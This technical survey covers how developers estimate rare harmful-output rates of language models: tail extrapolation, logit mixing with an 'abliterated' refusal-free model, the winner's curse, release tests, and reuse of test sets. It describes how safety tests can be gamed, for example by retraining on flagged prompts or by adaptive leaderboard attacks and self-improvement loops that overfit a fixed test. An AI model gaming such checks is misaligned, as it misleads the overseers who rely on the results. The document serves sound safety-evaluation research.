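Rank noise arises because nobody knows exactly how rare each test score is. The method assumes that one prompt in 1,001 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but in a particular test the true rate may be one in 300 or one in 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, the top scores are on average rarer than the method assumes, which biases the forecasts upwards. With ten fitted scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, the average bias is equivalent to forecasting for about 2.2 times too many prompts. This would help to explain why only 34% of the main forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. Assigning slightly different ranks can remove the average bias, but individual forecasts would still vary randomly, even for a model whose scores follow the line perfectly.

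The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too high if the model's highest scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster.

The error can be much larger when the test sample lacks a whole kind of input. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the chat model's prompts uses a jailbreak that works half of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, so the fitted line usually stays the same. The estimated flagged rate is then still 1.3 in a million, although the jailbreak alone adds 5 in a million to the true rate. Importance sampling failed in the same way when the sample contained no legal questions. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that fitting a better curve can't solve this if the scores on common inputs carry little information about rare inputs, and they propose training the model itself to be easier to forecast.

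The split assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of distance while their highest scores differ by an arbitrarily large amount, because a tiny share of very risky prompts hardly affects the distance. A developer can allow for a mismatch only if they know something about the tail. If high scores are at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, forecasting for ten times as many prompts compensates for the shift. In the worked example, that raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 6.5%.

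Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the method on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic and based the risk score on the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The eleven models were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For all eleven, the median forecast over 200 random draws was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

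These tests had only 44 prompts, but the error persisted in larger ones. In a separate analysis of a similar score on the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployments always ten times the size of the test, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. With 5,000 test prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five WildChat scores that Schwarzer and Niekum examined. They suspect that some of these scores have an upper limit that the line extends past, but they could not confirm this with their checks. A fixed safety margin is therefore hard to justify, because the size and direction of the error vary with the score and the test size.

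### Extrapolating from a less safe model

The forecasting method needs a failure probability for each prompt, and when a failure can take many forms, the tester has to sample replies to measure it. In a forum post from 2026, Pernice and Aranguri reduce the number of replies by measuring failures on models that lie between the tested model and an unsafe version of it. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, a version without the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests. At every token, they mix the two models' logits,

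logits(α) = α · logits(original) + (1 − α) · logits(unsafe),

then draw the next token from the mixture and repeat. At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the unsafe one. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, once the rate is below about 50%.

The procedure starts near the original model, at α = 0.95, and moves towards the unsafe model in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies at each step, until at least half the replies at a step are failures. It then moves back towards the original model, sampling up to 100 replies per step, and stops when a step produces no failures. Extending a line through the logarithms of the measured rates to α = 1 gives the estimated failure rate of the original model.

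If, for example, the failure rate is 30% at α = 0.6 and 3% at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold with every 0.1, and the line reaches 3 in 100,000 at α = 1. The tester never has to observe a failure that rare, but extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. With 100 replies at α = 0.7, the tester has about an 8% chance of seeing six or more failures instead of the expected three. Six failures would double the measured rate at α = 0.7 and make the estimate at α = 1 16 times too high.

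Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the model had refused in each of 100 replies. They checked how well the estimates separated requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000 from those that produced none. The method did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and better than importance sampling. This is evidence that it can rank prompts by risk, which is useful for finding the dangerous ones. The test doesn't show whether the estimated rates are accurate, because multiplying every estimate by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged. The result also comes from a single small model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

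### Estimating without a single failing input

Quadratic logit decomposition, the main activation-extrapolation method that Wu and Hilton tested, needs neither a failing input nor an unsafe model. As before, a failure occurs when one of their small transformers gives a particular target token the highest logit.

The method runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations just before a fixed matrix turns them into logits. It shifts and rescales these vectors so that their average is zero and their variance is the same in every direction. It then searches for the shortest vector that would make the model choose the target token. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely way for the failure to happen. The method splits each rescaled vector into a part a along the direction of this shortest vector and a part b containing everything else.

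The method then assumes that a and b are independent. If they are, the a from one input can go with the b from any other, so n inputs provide n² combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations for which the model would choose the target token:

q̂ = (number of pairs (i, j) for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target) / n².

Wu and Hilton used 65,536 inputs, which give about 4.3 billion pairs. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a's and count the matching pairs quickly, without checking each one.

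The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent, normally distributed numbers. If the failure requires their sum to be very large, the method needs about 1/√q inputs, where q is the failure rate, so a rate of one in 100 million takes about 10,000 inputs. If the failure depends on only one of the numbers, the method needs about 100 million, as many as plain sampling.

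The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions. Lower is better. The constant guess represents plain sampling, and the normal-curve method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
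| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Quadratic logit decomposition performed worse than both kinds of importance sampling at every model size, and it still performed worse when given more inputs. Wu and Hilton conclude that its independence assumption limits its accuracy, because extra inputs would have removed the error from an uneven split.

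They remain interested in the approach because search can fail completely on problems where estimation is easy. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. No feasible search can find an input that produces a particular string, so importance sampling would estimate that string's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

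Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, which had published a broader theory shortly before. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes describing the inputs by a probability distribution and calculating, layer by layer, how the network transforms it. The simplest version approximates the activations in every layer by a normal distribution, and the last layer gives the probability of failure. If a failure required 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the estimate would be 10⁻⁴⁰, and making it wouldn't require finding a failing input. But this assumes the features are independent. If one cause activated all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

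The same work describes two basic flaws in the layer-by-layer approach:

- **It forgets how the network computed something.** Suppose that one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers agree. They always do. An estimator that has lost track of the connection treats them as two coin flips and puts the probability of agreement at 50%.
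- **It has no good way to represent uncertainty about the network itself.** Suppose a network has N possible inputs and an even chance of failing on exactly one of them or on none, and no practical calculation can tell which. A sensible estimate is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to activations that real inputs can produce has to answer zero unless it finds the failing input. Without that restriction, it may predict failures that can never happen.

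Computing the exact failure rate is out of reach in general, because it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The Alignment Research Center therefore aims for estimates that are good given what is known about how the network was produced. It illustrates this with a logical formula made of 100 conditions, each true for 7/8 of random settings. If the conditions were independent, the formula would hold with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. That estimate is reasonable for a formula drawn at random, but it can be far too low for one that a training process picked because it is easy to satisfy. The center proposes to start by treating the network as random, then update the estimate with all the information that training used. This is still a research plan, and in 2024 the center reported that its methods had not beaten importance sampling.

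### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

All of these methods can produce extremely small numbers from modest amounts of data. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such numbers need special care. Their main example was the claim that particle colliders have only a minuscule chance of causing a disaster. A calculation of this sort gives the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also has to cover the case in which the argument is flawed:

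Pr(failure) = Pr(failure | sound) · Pr(sound) + Pr(failure | flawed) · Pr(flawed).

Suppose that a developer claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for the chat model, that the reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the rate would be 10⁻⁴ if it did. The overall probability is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is 100 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. At a billion uses a day, the developer should think it very likely that the model gives about one harmful reply daily, but should also allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that it gives 100,000.

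The chance of a flaw is a matter of judgement, so this calculation does not measure the failure rate. But 1 in 1,000 is a favourable assumption for the methods described here, given that more than a quarter of the main forecasts by Jones and colleagues were wrong by over a factor of ten. Allowing for a flaw also narrows the differences between candidates. If a second candidate has a claimed rate of 10⁻⁸ and the same possible flaw, the tenfold difference between the two claimed rates shrinks to about 9% once the flaw is included.

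Refining the extrapolation hardly changes this result, because the second term dominates. Plain testing can lower that term. If a test on 30,000 independent prompts produces no failures, it gives an upper limit of 10⁻⁴, which could serve as a cautious value for the flawed case. With 3 million prompts and no failures, the limit is 10⁻⁶, and the overall probability falls from 10⁻⁷ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This works only for flaws in the extrapolation, because a faulty detector or unrealistic test prompts would make the plain test unreliable too.

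## What goes wrong when the candidate with the lowest estimate is chosen?

A developer with several candidates will usually want to release the one with the lowest estimated failure rate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeated tests, the lowest one will on average be below that candidate's true failure rate. This is called the winner's curse. It happens because a candidate can rank first by being safe or by being lucky in testing, and luck contributes to most first-place results.

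The proof takes a few lines. Let qᵢ be the flagged rate of candidate i and q̂ᵢ its estimate. Call the candidate with the lowest estimate w and the candidate with the lowest flagged rate b. By definition q̂_w ≤ q̂_b and q_w ≥ q_b, so

q̂_w − q_w ≤ q̂_b − q_b.

Testing doesn't affect which candidate is b, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the winner's error, must therefore average zero or less. It averages less than zero if luck can ever put another candidate ahead of b.

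Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, makes the same argument about the highest of several estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) had named this effect for decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. When the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce this overestimate, because errors are then less likely to change which option ranks first. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22 in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*.

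### Twenty candidates that fail equally often

Suppose the developer of the chat model has 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 300 (0.333%). The developer tests each candidate on a separate set of 1,000 realistic prompts, using a perfect detector.

A single candidate has a (299/300)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5%, chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰, or about 51%. The rule of three gives that candidate a 95% upper limit of 0.3%, below its true failure rate. A limit that should be wrong at most 5% of the time is therefore wrong for the chosen candidate about half the time. The limit still works for any candidate picked in advance, but choosing the lowest of 20 estimates favors candidates whose limits are too low.

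The table repeats the calculation for pools of different sizes.

| Candidates | Average of the lowest estimate (true rate 0.333%) | Chance that the winner's 95% limit is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.233% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.140% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.090% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.052% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 97% |

The winner is no worse than the other candidates, so choosing it does no harm here, but believing its estimate does. If the target were 0.3%, the developer would have about an even chance of releasing a model that misses it, despite an apparently valid test result.

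These figures assume independent tests. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors reduce the bias, since an error common to all the options doesn't favour any of them. If all 20 candidates were near-copies that failed on the same prompts, and the developer gave them all the same test, the chance of a clean result would be 3.5% again. Checkpoints from one training run probably lie between these two cases.

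### Why rare failures make it worse

The bias is roughly proportional to the noise in the estimates, and for rare failures the noise is large compared with the rate. If each of the 20 candidates failed 30% of the time, the standard deviation of each estimate would be 1.45 percentage points, and the lowest estimate would average about 27.3%, which is 9% below the true rate. When the true rate is one failure in 300, the lowest estimate is on average 84% below the true rate.

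Measurements on ordinary benchmarks therefore make the problem look mild. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a sample of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 percentage points, on a benchmark with 988 tasks, to 3.86 on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the two leaders scored 79.2% and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Correcting for it would raise their failure rate from 20.8% to 21.7%, so the reported rate was only about 4% too low.

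To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. But the method doesn't help a developer whose candidates all show no failures, because every sample drawn from such results also contains no failures, so the estimated inflation is zero.

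Several candidates can also tie for the lowest estimate. If each of the 20 candidates failed once in 10,000 uses, about 18 of them would show no failures in 1,000 prompts, and the developer would have to choose among them by some other criterion. If instead 10 candidates failed once in 10,000 uses and the other 10 once in 1,000, about 13 would tie at zero, and a random choice among those would pick one of the worse models more than a quarter of the time.

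Unequal testing also distorts the choice. If all 20 candidates fail once in 300 uses, but ten get 10,000 test prompts and ten get only 300, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the lightly tested candidates shows no failures. A heavily tested one almost never will, so the winner nearly always comes from the group the developer knows least about. Even if the lightly tested candidates failed three times as often as the others, about 40% of the time one of them would show no failures and win.

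Ranking by upper limits removes this advantage. A test with no flags in 300 prompts gives a limit of 1%, while 33 flags in 10,000 prompts give a limit of about 0.44%. But upper limits don't remove the winner's curse, as with the 20 equally tested candidates.

The bias also builds up when a developer keeps selecting on the same test. In Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions in each round, and the best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the other questions fell by an amount within the noise.

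### Dividing the error allowance

The simplest correction is to share the 5% error allowance among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each upper limit gets an allowance of 0.25%, so the limit for a clean test of 1,000 prompts solves

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which gives q ≈ 0.6%.

The chance that any of the 20 limits is too low is then at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%, so the chance that the chosen candidate's limit is too low is also at most 5%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, requires each limit to be valid on its own and the developer to count every candidate tested, including the discarded ones. It doesn't require the candidates to fail independently, but it is stricter than necessary when they fail on the same prompts.

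The correction requires moderately more testing. To bring the limit for a clean test back down to 0.3%, the developer would need about 2,000 prompts per candidate instead of 1,000. The limit also grows slowly with the size of the pool. Even with 1,000 candidates, it would be only about 1% at 1,000 prompts each. But the correction doesn't help the developer identify the best candidate. If all the candidates get the same amount of testing, their order stays the same, including any ties.

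### Shrinking the estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend a different remedy, which treats each estimate with a measured amount of scepticism. The developer writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rates of candidates like these, and combines it with each candidate's results. For failure counts the convenient choice is a beta distribution. A Beta(10, 2990) prior has the same effect as an earlier test with 10 flags in 3,000 prompts. After k flags in n new prompts, the estimate is

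(10 + k) / (3,000 + n).

For a candidate with no flags in 1,000 prompts, this gives an estimate of 10/4,000, or 0.25%, with a Bayesian 95% upper limit of about 0.39%. The method also works when candidates are tested on different numbers of prompts. A candidate with no flags in 300 prompts gets an estimate of 0.30%, and one with 20 flags in 10,000 gets 0.23%, so the candidate tested on more prompts ranks first.

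If the candidates' true failure rates are spread out as the prior describes, choosing the lowest of these estimates produces no winner's curse. Each estimate is the average failure rate to expect given all the test results, and those results already determine which candidate won, so learning which one won doesn't change the estimate. In the 20-candidate example, the prior allows for a spread of about 0.1 percentage points, but every candidate fails at exactly 0.333%, so some bias remains. The winner's estimate averages 0.26%, which is still too low but much closer to the true rate than the uncorrected 0.052%.

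A prior that is wrong about the average can do more harm than no correction. Suppose the developer based the prior on last year's models, but the new candidates all fail once in 100 uses. Of 20 candidates, the one with the fewest flags would typically have four or five in 1,000 prompts. Its raw estimate would average about 0.46%, less than half the true rate, and shrinkage would lower it further, to about 0.37%. A prior that is too pessimistic can instead keep estimates too high. A new model that almost never fails would have to complete 7,000 prompts without a flag before its estimate fell to 0.1%.

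The prior's weight matters as much as its average. Beta(1, 299) also has an average of 0.333% but counts as only 300 earlier prompts. With this prior, a test that finds no failures in 1,000 prompts gives an estimate of 0.08% instead of 0.25%.

Ben-Haim objects that these distributions have to come from somewhere. One answer is to estimate the prior from the pool. In the 20-candidate example, the pool would produce about 67 flags in 20,000 prompts, enough to estimate the average failure rate with a standard error of about 12% of its value. A pool in which no candidate fails gives only an upper limit on that average and no information about how much the candidates differ. For very rare failures, the prior would have to come from older models or from judgement, and these are also the cases where it most influences the result.

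Hu and Tang tested a rule that used priors from pilot runs to accept or reject changes. With 16 selection questions, the rule's final accuracy averaged 2.1 points lower across four settings than a policy of keeping whatever scored better, a difference that chance could explain. The rule was clearly worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ending 5.7 points lower. The prior for that setting came from a single pilot run.

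I would not rely on shrinkage alone for a safety claim, given how much the answer depends on the prior.

Dividing the error allowance among the candidates is a safer basis for a public limit than shrinkage because it needs no prior, but shrinkage is more useful for deciding which candidates to test further.

### Choosing with the later evaluation in mind

Both corrections adjust the winner's numbers after testing. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, instead change how the winner is chosen, so that it is more likely to pass a later evaluation. They study policies that assign treatments to people. A model predicts how each person would respond to each treatment, and the naive policy gives each person the treatment with the best prediction, so it tends to choose treatments whose benefits the model has overestimated.

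The later evaluation uses data from a trial that assigned treatments at random. It uses the people who happened to get the treatment the policy would have given them, and reweights their outcomes as in importance sampling. A policy that differs greatly from the trial's random assignment matches few people, so its evaluation is noisy. For each level of predicted improvement, Bastani and colleagues therefore find the policy whose evaluation would have the smallest variance. The resulting policies range from the one most likely to show a statistically significant improvement to the one with the largest predicted improvement. Most of them still assign treatments partly at random, especially for people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

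Bastani and colleagues' main experiment used a trial of about 680,000 pharmacy patients that compared 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination with a control group. The model predicted that the naive policy would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the test data, the increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. An inference-aware policy achieved a similar increase that was significant at the 95% level. However, they seem to have chosen this policy based on its test results, which would bring back some of the winner's curse.

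They also simulated refugee resettlement, where the policy chooses a location for each refugee and the outcome is employment. When location made no difference to anyone's relative prospects, the inference-aware policies correctly showed no significant improvement. When it made a small difference, the naive policy's gain was not significant, while the new method's gains were similar but significant at up to the 99% level.

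The method makes a real improvement easier to confirm, but its predictions in the vaccine study were still far too optimistic. A developer could apply the same idea by preferring candidates that stay close to a model with many logged outputs, since reweighting those outputs would give a more precise estimate. The experiments offer little evidence about how well this would work for rare failures. The outcome in the vaccine study was common, with about a quarter of the patients getting vaccinated.

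All of these methods need an evaluation that is right on average for any one candidate, and a model's predictions may not be. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built another refugee simulation, in which no policy could beat random assignment. When they evaluated policies with a model's predictions instead of reweighted outcomes, they estimated employment gains of around 60%. Fitting a separate model on separate data for the evaluation doesn't reliably fix this, because both models can make the same systematic errors. Extrapolated failure rates carry a similar risk. If the fitted line runs too low for some candidates, selection will favour them, and repeating the extrapolation on new prompts can reproduce the error.

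## When does a held-out test justify a claim about a tuned model?

Developers usually guard against an overly optimistic estimate by keeping a held-out set out of training and selection. If the developer runs the chat model on this set only after tuning is finished, the winner's curse can't affect the result, because the luck that helped the model get selected came from other data. But this argument covers only one test of one finished model. It weakens if the developer uses a formula that doesn't suit rare events, tests again after a failure, or lets a learned model decide what counts as a failure.

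### Releasing a model only if it passes

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made this kind of check a requirement on the training algorithm itself. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g of unwanted behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted error probability δ. The designer must then build an algorithm a that satisfies

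Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, which vary at random, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns. Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. In 200 trials, a standard algorithm often returned treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised exactly that. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data.

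Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write replies that score well under a learned model of human preferences. Their version, HC-RLHF, uses two learned models: a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness. It has four steps:

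1. Split the prompts into two parts.
2. On the larger part, train a candidate to maximise the reward while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold. The margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the later test.
3. Generate replies to the m prompts in the other part, score them with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence limit on the average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is no higher than the threshold. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can keep the old model.

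The upper limit comes from Student's t-test:

average cost + t · s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on δ and m.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and compared them with models trained by Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the same average cost without the margin or the test. For the Llama model, a GPT-4o mini judge compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts and found HC-RLHF's less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on resampled data with δ set to 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. Even if the 30 runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would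 reject an unsafe one.

In another experiment, they held back 4,000 prompts for the test and tried five thresholds, with one run each. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest thresholds, and HC-RLHF met all five. In both experiments, "safe" meant a low average cost according to the cost model that had guided training.

### Choosing a bound for rare failures

A model can have a low average harm score and still give rare, very harmful replies. If ordinary replies score −5 and one in 1,000 scores +20, the average is −4.975, almost the same as the −5 of a model that never gives a harmful reply. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes the related point that during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the average loss of safety can stay within its limit while the model becomes less safe on a nontrivial fraction of safety prompts.

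The Seldonian procedure can be adapted to failure rates. The developer can score each reply 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not, so that the average is the flagged rate, and use the failure-rate target as the threshold. The result then depends heavily on the formula for the upper limit. As an alternative to the t-test, Chittepu and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality, which for scores between 0 and 1 sets the limit at

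average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The table shows how many outputs a developer would need, with no flags at all, to claim a given flagged rate with 95% confidence.

| Formula | Clean outputs for 1 in 10,000 | Clean outputs for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 2 (not valid) | 2 (not valid) |
| Exact binomial | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 86,000 | 8.6 million |
| Hoeffding | 150 million | 1.5 trillion |

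When there are no flags, the t-test gives an upper limit of zero on the failure rate, as does the simple interval from introductory courses. The formula assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which for rare failures is true only if the test is large enough to produce many flags. Suppose the target is 1 in 10,000 and the model fails three times as often. With 4,000 test prompts, it would have a 30% chance of producing no flags and therefore passing.

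Hoeffding's inequality has the opposite problem. It is valid for any scores between 0 and 1, so its limit must hold even in the most variable case, where half the scores are 0 and half are 1. The exact binomial limit is much lower because it accounts for how little scores of 0 and 1 vary when their average is tiny. A developer whose detector gives graded scores can't use the binomial formula, but can use the empirical Bernstein bound, which estimates the variance from the data and needs only about three times as many samples.

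### Testing again after a failure

A developer who gets "No Solution Found" will usually change the model and try again. If ten unsafe candidates each face a 5% test on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Even a single test gives less assurance about the models that pass it than its 95% confidence level suggests. Suppose one candidate in ten fails at half the target rate and the other nine fail slightly more often than the target allows. If passing requires no failures in 30,000 outputs, 22% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones will pass. Since most candidates are bad, about two-thirds of those that pass miss the target.

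Reusing test prompts can be better or worse than using fresh ones. If the developer fixes all ten candidates in advance, the chance that at least one passes ranges from 5%, if they all pass or fail together, to 50%, if no two ever pass on the same data. But the chance can approach 100% if the developer uses the failures to change the model. Suppose the chat model fails on 5 in 10,000 prompts, and a test on 30,000 prompts produces 15 flags. The developer trains the model to refuse those 15 prompts and tests it again on the same set. The second test produces no flags, which would normally support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, but the true failure rate is still about 5 in 10,000.

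With fresh prompts, the developer can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance among the attempts. With ten planned attempts, each test gets 0.5% and needs about 53,000 clean outputs instead of 30,000. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, attempt t can get an allowance of 5%/(t(t + 1)), because these allowances never add up to more than 5%. The tenth attempt then needs 77,000 clean outputs, and the ten tests together need about 630,000 prompts.

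### Stopping when the results look good

A developer can also test one candidate repeatedly by checking the results as they come in. With a target of 1 in 10,000, the exact limit falls below the target after 30,000 outputs with no flags, 47,000 with one, or 63,000 with two. A developer who checks at all three points and stops at the first success has about a 9.4% chance of passing a model whose flagged rate equals the target, instead of 5%. More checks raise that chance.

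Sequential tests let the developer check the results any number of times. One simple version starts with a score of 1. Each clean output multiplies the score by (1 − 0.00005)/(1 − 0.0001), or about 1.00005, and each flag halves it. The developer claims that the model is below the target rate if the score ever reaches 20. For a model at or above the target rate, the score's expected value never exceeds 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

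With no flags, the sequential test takes 60,000 outputs, twice as many as the fixed test. In return, a flag lengthens the test by about 14,000 outputs instead of ending it. A model that fails at half the target rate always passes eventually, after about 195,000 outputs on average. A fixed test of 170,000 outputs that allows ten flags would pass the same model only about 75% of the time. The sequential test covers only one candidate, so a developer with several also needs an error budget.

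### Reusing a test set with limited feedback

Fresh realistic prompts are scarce, so developers want to reuse test sets. They can do so safely if they learn very little from the results. Suppose a developer learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops at the first pass. The developer then reaches a tenth candidate only if the first nine failed. Because the developer knows this in advance, the test data can't affect what the tenth candidate will be. The ten candidates are therefore effectively fixed before testing, and ten tests with an allowance of 0.5% each can all use the same 53,000 prompts.

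More detailed feedback creates more possible histories, and the error budget has to cover the candidate that would follow from each one. If every failed test came with one of ten grades, there would be a billion possible histories before the tenth test, and that test would need about 260,000 clean outputs. If the developer could read the flagged conversations, there would be too many histories for a useful limit. But those conversations are what engineers most need to fix the model, so the natural solution is to keep a separate set of prompts for debugging.

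The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, allows more feedback by adding random noise, so that no answer depends much on any single test example. The method is less suited to rare failures because the noise must hide the effect of one example. A claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 based on 30,000 prompts depends on the difference between no flags and three, so the test set would have to be much larger.

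Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Submitters therefore usually learn only that a submission wasn't a clear improvement. For a fixed accuracy, the test set must grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Answering k questions that each depend on earlier answers instead takes a test set that grows with √k. Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

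*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when developers care about more than one measure. Suppose three candidates have failure scores of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two kinds of task. The second leads if both tasks count equally, and each of the others leads if only its better task counts. All three therefore set a record under some weighting, and each record reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that the necessary test set size grows exponentially with the number of measures until it reaches the √k level, which can happen with only about log k measures. This remains true even if the leaderboard names only the winner. The growth is considerably slower if users can compare models on only one measure at a time, without weighted averages.

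They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. From two existing models they built thousands of routers, each of which used a random rule to decide which model answered each prompt. They kept the rules that seemed good according to the leaderboard and combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard published only record overall scores, the combined router came first on the reused data in 49% of trials on average. When the leaderboard published the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, the figure rose to 95%. The combined router never came first on held-out data in either case.

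These attacks used up to 32,768 submissions and deliberately searched for noise. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does anything similar.

### When AI agents do the tuning

Automated search makes it more realistic to make many attempts. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied a language model that repeatedly modified a program for classifying forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight modifications, and the best one replaced the current program if it passed a test on a fixed evaluation set. A replacement counted as false if it didn't improve accuracy on 50,000 separate examples.

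Their method, REUSE, tells the search only which proposal, if any, it accepted. It then divides the error allowance among all the proposals that could arise from any sequence of decisions. In round t, after p replacements, each of K proposals gets the allowance

α · w_t · v_p / (C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹),

where α is the total allowance and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the p replacements happened. The weights w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) each add up to at most 1. The table shows the results with 2,000 evaluation examples, over 30 runs.

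| Rule for accepting a change | False replacements in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) | Overstatement of the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Equal error allowance for every test | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE improved the program much more than equal allowances did, although it guards against more kinds of error. This is partly because it uses more of its total allowance early, when large improvements are still available. With a total allowance of 5%, each first-round proposal gets about 0.16%, 50 times the equal share. But with 10,000 evaluation examples, equal allowances did almost as well, gaining 6.90 points against 7.19 for REUSE.

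Simply accepting the best score produced an equally good program. False replacements hardly reduced the final accuracy, but they made the measured gain less trustworthy, which matters more for a safety claim than for ordinary engineering.

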